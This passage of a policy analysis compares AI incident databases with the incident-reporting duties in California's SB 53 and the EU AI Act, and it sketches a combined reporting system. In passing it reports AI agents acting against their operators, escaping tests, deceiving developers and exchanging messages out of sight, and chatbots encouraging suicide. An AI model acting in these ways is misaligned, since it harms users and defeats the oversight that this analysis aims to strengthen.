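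Classifying incidents by harm is closer to how the laws work. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates observable injury, loss or damage from intangible harm, and has categories for physical health, financial loss and human rights. But applying it takes a lot of work, because two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. Annotators had covered only 214 incidents by 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

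The MIT researchers adapted CSET's list into ten types of harm and had a language model rate each incident's severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* notes that only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage, so the environmental part of the EU definition would rarely apply to these incidents.

Deaths and injuries are harder to total, because they can fall under several of the seven domains. A fatal car crash usually counts as a system failure, while a chatbot-linked suicide may count as human-computer interaction. Failures of control are also hard to pick out, because the system-safety domain includes both an agent that acts against its operators' wishes and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared the fields in all four collections and found that only the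 AI Incident Database records anything about how an agent failed, in optional fields on autonomy and causes. Anyone looking for events like those in SB 53's loss-of-control clause would have to read the entries one by one.

The pattern changes when only incidents involving an identifiable company are counted. Allmendinger and colleagues separately analyzed 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In about 42%, a system failed, made errors or came under attack, and about 11% involved discriminatory or toxic content that affected groups or society. Misuse fell to 8%, mainly because nobody had named the provider or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents. Such gaps would also weaken a reporting duty, because if a scammer clones a voice and the victim cannot tell which product made the recording, the provider may never learn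 that it has something to report.

The companies had disclosed just 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their own filings. Investor disclosure rules do not require them to report every harm, so the low number is not evidence that they broke the law, but it suggests how much mandatory reporting could add to the public record.

### How many entries each definition might cover

The tracker's categories do not match the legal definitions, but they allow a rough estimate. The estimate uses the version with about 1,217 entries, a total calculated from the published figures, in which 426 incidents make up 35% of the entries. It assumes that every allegation is true and that each event happened in both California and the EU. The fractions below are guesses that readers can replace with their own.

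None of SB 53's four clauses covers fraud unless a model steals more than $1 billion in a single incident without human supervision. The five smaller domains are also excluded, because unfair treatment, leaked data and bad advice are not listed routes to harm. The remaining 30% of entries are 97 malicious incidents other than fraud and about 268 system failures. Most of these involve cars, robots, face recognition and other software far below California's computing threshold. If one in ten involved a frontier model, and one in ten of those caused harm by a route listed in the law, about four entries would qualify, or 0.3% of the total. If both rates were one in four, 23 entries would qualify, or 2%.

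The injury requirement makes a large difference. The first estimate would rise from 0.3% to 3% if loss of control and theft of model weights were reportable without injury, and if every remaining case involving a frontier model counted.

The estimate for the EU definition needs more assumptions, because every domain contains some incidents that would meet it.

| Group in the tracker | Share of entries | Assumed to cause any of the four harms | Assumed to infringe rights |
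|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 27% | Three-quarters | Half |
| Other malicious use | 8% | Half | A quarter |
| System safety and failures | 22% | Half | A tenth |
| The other five domains | 43% | Three-fifths | Half |
| **All entries** | **100%** | **61%** | **39%** |

The figure for fraud is high because many scams use a real person's face or voice, which can breach data-protection law, and others cost the victims a lot of money. It is also the easiest figure to dispute. The Commission's draft describes harm to property in terms of things the owner can no longer use, so lost savings may not count. A provider could also argue that its software did not malfunction and a criminal caused the harm. Without fraud, the total falls to 41% and the figure for the rights clause alone falls to 26%.

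The Commission's proposed "large scale" test would have a bigger effect. If one rights case in five passed it, the rights share would fall from 39% to 8% and the total to 30%. Leaving out fraud as well would lower the total to 20%.

These percentages show how many incidents meet the definition of a serious incident, but the duties to report cover fewer. The tracker's language model put 35% of incidents in the EU's high-risk category, so Article 73 could cover at most about that share. If the four harms were as common in that category as in the whole set, Article 73 would cover 21% of all entries. Article 55 would add incidents that involve the most capable general-purpose models, such as some deepfakes and chatbot-linked deaths.

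The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap between the two definitions would remain even if they changed considerably. The lowest EU total here, 20%, is about ten times the highest estimate for SB 53 as enacted. SB 53's share is low because of the law's purpose, but this also means California's summaries will contain almost nothing about the harms that the databases mostly record.

### What the databases miss and what they count twice

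Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass through to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and pass it on. The database must then collect the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If half the cases reaching each of these six filters got through, only one in 64 would end up in the database.

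The filters favour highly visible events and those reported in English. If a chatbot gives a shocking answer in English that goes viral and forces the company to apologise, the incident will almost certainly be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. Stanford HAI finds the same bias towards English-language media and highly visible events in the AI Incident Database, but still prefers that database because its records are more reliable. AIM's multilingual search should reduce the language bias, but it cannot find incidents that nobody has written about.

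Discrimination often enters the record only because a researcher looked for it. One entry that Allmendinger and colleagues reproduce concerns speech-recognition software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Stanford researchers ran recorded interviews through all five products and found that, on average, they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A person using one of these products would have noticed some mistakes but could not have known that other people got fewer. The finding is a single entry, even though it concerns five products with many users.

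Mengesha and colleagues show that the number of database entries can be a misleading measure of harm. They looked for conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But some of the twelve described whole populations of users, and a language model estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm.

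AIM, by contrast, returned too many entries. It listed 85 matches for the two years, 77 of them for 2025, but only four individual cases were left after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the issue. One reason for the duplicates is that AIM processes articles in a four-day window. If a newspaper reports a death in March and the family sues in June, AIM may record two incidents.

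The researchers then estimated the real number from OpenAI's published figures on suicidal users and the quality of ChatGPT's replies. They arrived at about 2.4 million such conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots performed like ChatGPT, but it is far larger than the number of entries.

Over the same period, the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. The share of conversations with a bad reply fell from roughly 60% to 33%, but the total number of bad replies rose. Someone who saw only the rising number of incidents would probably have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user. The jump from 233 to 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database could likewise reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from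 journalists.

The databases also lag behind the harms. In the merged set, the database's date for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates. A reporting duty would probably bring many incidents to light sooner, although its deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of the harm.

The largest gap in the databases' coverage is incidents inside AI companies. Only 2% of the tracker's entries happened before a system's release. The true share must be higher, since developers spend months training and testing models before anyone else can use them. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reported the messages its agents were exchanging in May 2026. Ezell and colleagues point out that even when an incident becomes public, the entry usually lacks sensitive evidence such as the agent's written reasoning, because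 companies don't have to share it with a database.

### How far classifiers agree

Most of the percentages above depend on labels that language models assigned based on news reports. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how well language models do this labelling. Two experts independently classified ten incidents and then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared the labels from eight language models with the experts' agreed classifications.

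The experts often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk levels. The models did worst on the EU levels, where four of the eight scored below 0. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, so the result may not hold for others. They plan a larger study that keeps some incidents back for testing.

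This matters for the estimates above, since the 35% for high-risk systems comes from the classification that the models found hardest. It also matters for the law, because if two experts who read the same reports cannot agree on how severe a harm was, two providers could honestly reach different conclusions about whether their own incidents were "serious".

Allmendinger and colleagues got much better results. Their main language model's agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents was 0.92, on a similar scale, and its agreement with a second model on the type of risk was 0.88 to 0.90. This may be partly because their labels covered the kind of harm and who was involved, but not severity. They had also written detailed rules for close calls, such as whether a fake video belongs with fraud or with political disinformation. For regulators, this suggests that a definition with worked rules for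 borderline cases produces more consistent answers than a general word like "serious". However, both models were versions of Claude and may share some mistakes.

### What past counts can prove

Critics of a law like California's SB 53 could easily cite the databases, which contain thousands of frauds, fakes, crashes and unfair decisions but no AI catastrophe on the scale that the law describes. They could argue that reports about harms that occur every week would give regulators, who have few staff, much more to investigate and learn from than a reporting duty that hardly ever applies.

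However, a short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is small. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the probability of ten years without one would be about 90%. Even if the chance were 26% a year, that probability would be about 5%. The relevant record is also much shorter than ten years, because models above California's threshold are so recent. Incidents involving older systems, such as a 2018 car that misclassified a road sign, provide almost no evidence about what an agent could do in 2027.

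People who worry more about present harms can fairly reply that if no count of incidents could lower the estimated risk of catastrophe, supporters of catastrophic-risk laws could justify almost any rule by pointing to an event that has not happened. Those supporters should be able to name evidence that would change their minds.

Smaller warnings are probably the best evidence of whether loss of control is a real danger. If it is, agents should sometimes escape from tests, deceive their operators or break into other systems without causing a disaster. Many years of well-monitored use without such events would be a good reason to worry less. Such events occurred at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026, which is a reason to take the danger seriously. But this evidence is useful only if someone records it, and SB 53 mostly requires reports only after an injury. People who fear a catastrophe therefore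 have a particularly strong reason to want near misses reported. Even so, a group that used stolen model weights to make a weapon might give no warning.

Likewise, the small number of entries about biased lending does not show that biased lending is rare, because the filters remove most cases. Mengesha and colleagues treat missing data as a reason not to make an estimate, and they decline to give one when the plausible figures differ by a factor of more than 100. By that standard, database counts cannot show how likely a catastrophe is or how common hidden discrimination is. The reliable entries do give a minimum for how often each harm has happened, and they establish that fraud, unfair treatment and injuries from AI have occurred.

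For some of these harms, more incident reports would not help much. Mengesha and colleagues argue that sexual deepfakes are now common enough for population surveys to measure, and that private harms, such as conversations about suicide, call for data from chatbot companies. An incident report is more useful when the event is unusual enough for someone to investigate its cause.

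## Whether one reporting channel could collect both kinds of harm

"One channel" can mean one definition of an incident, one form and one place to send it, or one authority that handles the reports. A government can have any of these without the others.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies one definition of a serious incident to every high-risk system, but the reports go to different authorities depending on the country and the use. In the United States, the Coast Guard runs a shared entry point called the National Response Center. According to Wei and Heim, it takes reports of very different incidents and forwards them to other agencies. For example, reports of ecological damage go to the Environmental Protection Agency, and reports of railway accidents go to the Federal Railroad Administration. Although the Federal Aviation Administration is a single authority, it maintains at least eight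 separate voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and other workers.

Article 55 already sets one definition, one form and one main recipient for both kinds of harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The form would be the easiest of these to extend beyond those models, because governments could share it without agreeing on what is serious or who should investigate.

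### What a common form could contain

The OECD has designed such a form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible items from four sources: two incident databases, a portal for product recalls and the OECD's own scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the ten items that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the resulting 29 are compulsory:

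- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system is related to it;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The severity options run from "hazard" through "incident" to "disaster", so the same form can record a near miss or a catastrophe. The types of harm include physical, psychological and economic harm, damage to critical infrastructure, and harm to human or fundamental rights, and a reporter can tick several. The options for how the AI was involved include a failure to comply with the law. That option would suit a lending model that discriminates as its designers intended, a case that fits awkwardly under the EU's idea of an "incident".

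The optional items include the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisations that developed or deployed it. Making these optional suits members of the public, who may not know which product was used to reject them. A provider does know, however, and an authority can hardly forward a report or connect it with others without these details. Perset and colleagues allow governments to make more items compulsory, and a government that wanted to route reports would have to do so. The form also has no specific item for stolen model weights or for a model that deceives its developer. A company could describe either in the free text, but that would be harder to sort with software than a ticked box.

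The OECD form does not determine which events companies must report, how quickly or to whom, so California could adopt it without adding rights violations to SB 53, and the EU could adopt it without changing its definition of a serious incident.

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose standard contents for compulsory reports, which could also guide voluntary ones. Each report would cover the type of event, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. They had earlier proposed a "federated" system that would take compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from citizens. Government, companies and non-profits would all use the same reporting standard, so the system would not need a single central office.

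Sidhu and colleagues compared Dixon and Frase's technical section with the European Commission's. They found that the Commission mainly asks for details that identify the product, such as serial numbers and software versions, while Dixon and Frase also ask for documents describing the model and its data. Dixon and Frase would record how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. Both would be valuable in discrimination cases, where a small harm may recur thousands of times. However, a company may not know either when it first reports, and Sidhu and colleagues suggest leaving such items for a follow-up.

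Dixon and Frase also want companies to report every incident, however minor, along with near misses. This would end arguments about whether a rights infringement was "serious" enough to report, but it would greatly increase the number of reports.

### Who should report, and to whom

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. Catastrophic risks and rights harms call for different decisions on several of these.

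The developer is usually the first to know when model weights are stolen or an agent escapes, but the first sign of discrimination may come from an applicant, a caseworker or the employer that uses the software. People with a complaint rarely go to the government first. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A reporting channel for rights violations that relied on victims to contact an authority would therefore miss most of what they know, unless the businesses they complain to had to pass it on.

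Voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough for severe harm. According to one analysis cited by Wei and Heim, manufacturers subject to compulsory rules submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. But voluntary reports can reveal what a company has missed or would prefer to hide, especially if employees can make them anonymously, because fear of reprisal is a main reason people don't report. The drawback of anonymity is that investigators can't ask the person for more evidence.

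Regulators usually run compulsory reporting systems, while bodies with no power to punish can more easily gain the trust of voluntary reporters. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make their own supervision look poor.

### Rules for sorting a mixed set of reports

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, wrote rules for deciding when an incident needs action by more than one country. A national office could use the same steps to sort reports about both kinds of harm. The rules ask, in order:

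1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Is the system in scope?
3. Does the incident require immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern?
5. Has it caused severe harm?
6. Does its spread call for action across borders?
7. Will irreversible harm affect other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, could the same failure happen elsewhere?

The answers lead to escalation, an alert or no international action.

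Any of three events requires immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals the weights of a dangerous model and the developer cannot confirm that the theft is contained; or the developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down a system. Gomez and colleagues reserve this step for urgent, irreversible dangers whose results no single party can see. A biased credit model would usually not qualify, because its harm builds slowly and a lender can reverse a refusal. A system that might wrongly send asylum seekers back to danger could come much closer to qualifying.

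The step on patterns is more useful for rights harms. It counts incidents together if they share a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, and occur within about 30 days. The window is about 60 days for similar ways of using AI and about 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. This could reveal discrimination spread across several companies, which the EU and Californian rules provide no way to count together.

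When Gomez and colleagues tried their rules on ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The rules worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear role, such as state-backed hackers using Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure. They worked less well on small harms spread across many people.

Gomez and colleagues give two accounts of how the sexualised Grok images score. In one passage, the images pass the severity test when counted together. In another, they do not reach the required level in any category, and the case escalates only because the harm crossed borders, with regulators in twelve jurisdictions investigating. The second account is more detailed and probably the better guide. The scale's top levels depend on tangible losses, so it measures humiliation and distress poorly. It also rates an image of a child no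 more severely than one of an adult.

One of the incidents that led to no action was military targeting in Gaza, which would have had the highest severity of the ten. Gomez and colleagues excluded it because it was military, although their written rules exclude no field. Another was a Canadian school shooting. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but had not alerted the police. "No action" here means no international response, so a national authority might still want a report.

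One of their recommendations would make a rights duty easier to apply. For harm that never stops, they suggest reporting an abnormal rise, much as banks monitor fraud against an expected level. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. An authority would learn little from a weekly report that such users exist, but a doubling of the rate would be important news.

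They also recommend replacing legal tests with measurable ones agreed in advance. For instance, a lender might have to report if its software approved one group at less than 80% of the rate for another. It could report first and argue later about whether the difference was lawful. This would largely solve the problem under Article 73 that a provider must decide whether somebody broke discrimination law before it knows whether to report.

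### A combined system

One system could combine these proposals, with a single entry point and a short core form but separate thresholds, deadlines and authorities. The core form would contain the OECD's seven compulsory items plus the date, the country, the AI system and the companies involved. Answers to a few yes-or-no questions about theft, loss of control, injury and unequal treatment would determine where the report went.

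| | Signs of a possible catastrophe | Harm to rights |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One of the three events that require immediate escalation, with or without injury | A set gap between groups, a large privacy breach, or grave harm to one person |
| Who must report | The developer | The provider and the deployer |
| First report | Within 24 hours | Within 15 days |
| Lead authority | A security or emergency agency | An equality or data-protection body, with technical help from the AI regulator |
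| What the public sees | Yearly totals | A summary of each case, without personal data |

Other deaths and injuries, such as a suicide linked to a chatbot, would need a third route, to a health or product-safety authority. A reasonable deadline would be ten days, the limit for deaths in Article 73.

Suppose a developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model. Nobody has been hurt, so SB 53's clause on weights doesn't require it to report the theft to California. In the combined system, the developer ticks "theft" and "not contained" and sends the core form within a day, before it knows who copied the weights. The security agency can then warn other developers that use the same storage software. If the thief also took customers' personal data, the developer ticks another box to send a copy to the data-protection authority.

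Suppose that 30 town councils use the same software to choose benefit claims for fraud checks. A caseworker notices that many of the selected claimants were born abroad, and her council tells the provider. The provider combines the results from all 30 councils and finds that the software selects 9% of claims from people born abroad and 3% of other claims. The gap exceeds the threshold, so the provider reports it within 15 days without waiting for a court ruling. The equality body asks for technical tests, and the security agency does not have to read the report.

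If a second provider reports a similar gap four months later, the office running the entry point might find that both companies bought data from the same supplier. It would miss this connection if it used the 30-day window that Gomez and colleagues suggest for technical causes. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance count related failures over six months, which seems a better period for discrimination cases.

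### Objections to combining them

The most obvious worry is that a warning of catastrophe could get lost among thousands of other reports. Suppose an office receives 20,000 reports a year, or 80 each working day, and ten of the 20,000 contain signs of a possible catastrophe. If its staff can read 60 a day in order of arrival, after six months they have a backlog of 2,500, and a new report waits about eight weeks to be read.

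If the yes-or-no questions flagged nine of the ten warnings and wrongly flagged 1% of the other reports, the office would have 209 flagged reports a year, less than one a day, and could read each on the day it arrived. Even if they wrongly flagged 5%, it would have about four a day. The tenth warning would still be in the long queue. Separate channels would not necessarily get it read sooner, because a company that failed to recognise the danger would probably have sent its report to the wrong channel.

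A shared system would also have to keep some information secret and make other information public. Details of a security weakness can help attackers, whereas applicants and equality groups need to know which hiring tools have discriminated. The usual solution would be to set different access rules for different parts of a report, but a single database of stolen models, security flaws and personal data would still be a target for hackers. It would be safer for the entry point to keep only the core forms and for each authority to hold the sensitive evidence. An analyst looking for a pattern would then have to ask several authorities for the details, which loses some of the benefit of combining the reports.

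Another objection is that developers cannot report harms they never see, such as a bank's unfair refusals of credit. This is a strong argument against a combined duty that applies only to developers, which is what simply adding a rights clause to SB 53 would create. It is a weaker argument against a shared entry point, because a shared form makes it much easier to match separate reports from the bank and the developer about the same model. Automated monitoring misses many incidents even inside companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

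The authorities also need different skills. An emergency agency would struggle to decide whether a hiring criterion was justified, and few equality bodies could judge whether an AI agent had escaped its test environment. Routing reports to the right authority deals with this only if the forms are accurate and the authorities cooperate. Some incidents fall under both authorities, as when an agent breaks into a company and takes people's private data. One authority would have to lead, or each might assume that the other was handling it.

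The legal consequences of reporting are harder to reconcile. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians were more likely to report an incident if the law protected the report from disclosure in court. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records. But victims of discrimination often need the company's evidence to prove their case, so protecting reports from disclosure could harm the people rights-based laws are meant to help. A government could protect the wording of a report while leaving the underlying records open to the courts. Even then, a company's lawyers may treat every question on a shared form, including those about near misses, as a possible source of liability. This is probably the best reason to keep at least some reports in a separate system.

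A shared form would reduce paperwork. From January 2027, if a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone, the developer might have to notify Cal OES, New York's new office, two Illinois authorities and the AI Office. With a shared form, it could answer the common questions once and add whatever each authority needs. The form would have to stay short, though, because a small deployer with a complaint about one product will not answer 29 questions that mostly do not apply to it.

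### Near misses and what they cost

Wei and Heim cite research from other industries suggesting that reducing near misses reduces harmful events. In tests by Gomez and colleagues, the question about near misses was the most useful for incidents that could have been much worse. Researchers got into the exposed database of one platform for AI agents in less than three minutes. It held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. The researchers told the platform, which closed the gap within hours. A report could have prompted similar platforms to check their own systems.

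Collecting every near miss would require many staff. Suppose a country receives 500 reports of harm a year and near misses are 300 times as common, the upper estimate from medicine. The country would then receive 150,000 near-miss reports a year. At half an hour each, reading them would take 75,000 hours, or the work of about 42 full-time staff, which is more than the AI Office had for AI safety in July 2026.

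Gomez and colleagues propose sending an alert only if the near miss could have caused severe harm and the same failure could plausibly affect other companies' systems or other countries. If one near miss in a hundred met both conditions, the office would have 1,500 to read, which would take one person less than half a year. The companies would still have to examine the rest, and they could use their judgement to leave out embarrassing cases.

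Reporting rules need more care with near misses that involve rights. If a lender finds in testing that a new model is biased and never uses it, nobody has been harmed, and a duty to report the result would give lenders a reason to test less. SB 53 avoids the same problem by exempting tests for deception. The case for reporting would be stronger if the model were already in use and staff had been quietly overturning its unfair refusals, because another lender might use the same model without staff who catch them.

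Requiring reports of only the few most dangerous near misses, and collecting the others through a voluntary, confidential system, would avoid most of these drawbacks. Banking offers some support for keeping penalties out of near-miss reporting. International rules encourage banks to use near misses in planning for risks, but do not count them directly when calculating how much capital a bank must hold, so recording a near miss does not automatically raise that amount.

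### What other industries have done

American aviation has both compulsory and confidential reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, while pilots and others can voluntarily send reports to NASA, which removes their names. The NASA system has received two million reports, which suggests that compulsory reporting does not have to discourage voluntary reporting. This supports a separate system for near misses, but not separate systems for catastrophes and rights violations, because both aviation systems concern safety.

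Aviation may also be an unusually favourable case. The FAA involved the industry early in designing the NASA system, and it runs some other programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist at AI companies. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. When the railways copied the NASA system, some companies joined but later left because they considered it ineffective. A confidential system for AI would need to show developers fairly soon that other people's reports were helping them.

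The National Response Center is closer to the combined system, because its callers do not need to know which agency is responsible. But it mainly takes reports of visible events such as spills and train accidents. A rejected tenant may not know that software was involved. A single contact point would make reporting simpler for that tenant but would not help them notice the discrimination.

Cybersecurity reporting in the United States is uncoordinated. Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The agencies cannot easily combine the reports to see what is happening nationally. AI reporting is new enough to avoid this problem. Perset and colleagues argue that aligning separate systems later would be costly and inefficient.

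California has yet to make many of these decisions. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) include how the state sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape its management of AI risks for years. One inexpensive step would be for Cal OES to accept a copy of the report that a developer has already sent to the AI Office. The developer would need to add only why the event qualifies under SB 53 and whether it involved internal use of the model. California would then learn who was harmed and what caused the harm, which its own form is not required to cover. It would not receive reports of any additional rights infringements, because developers would send the copy only for events that already meet SB 53's definition.
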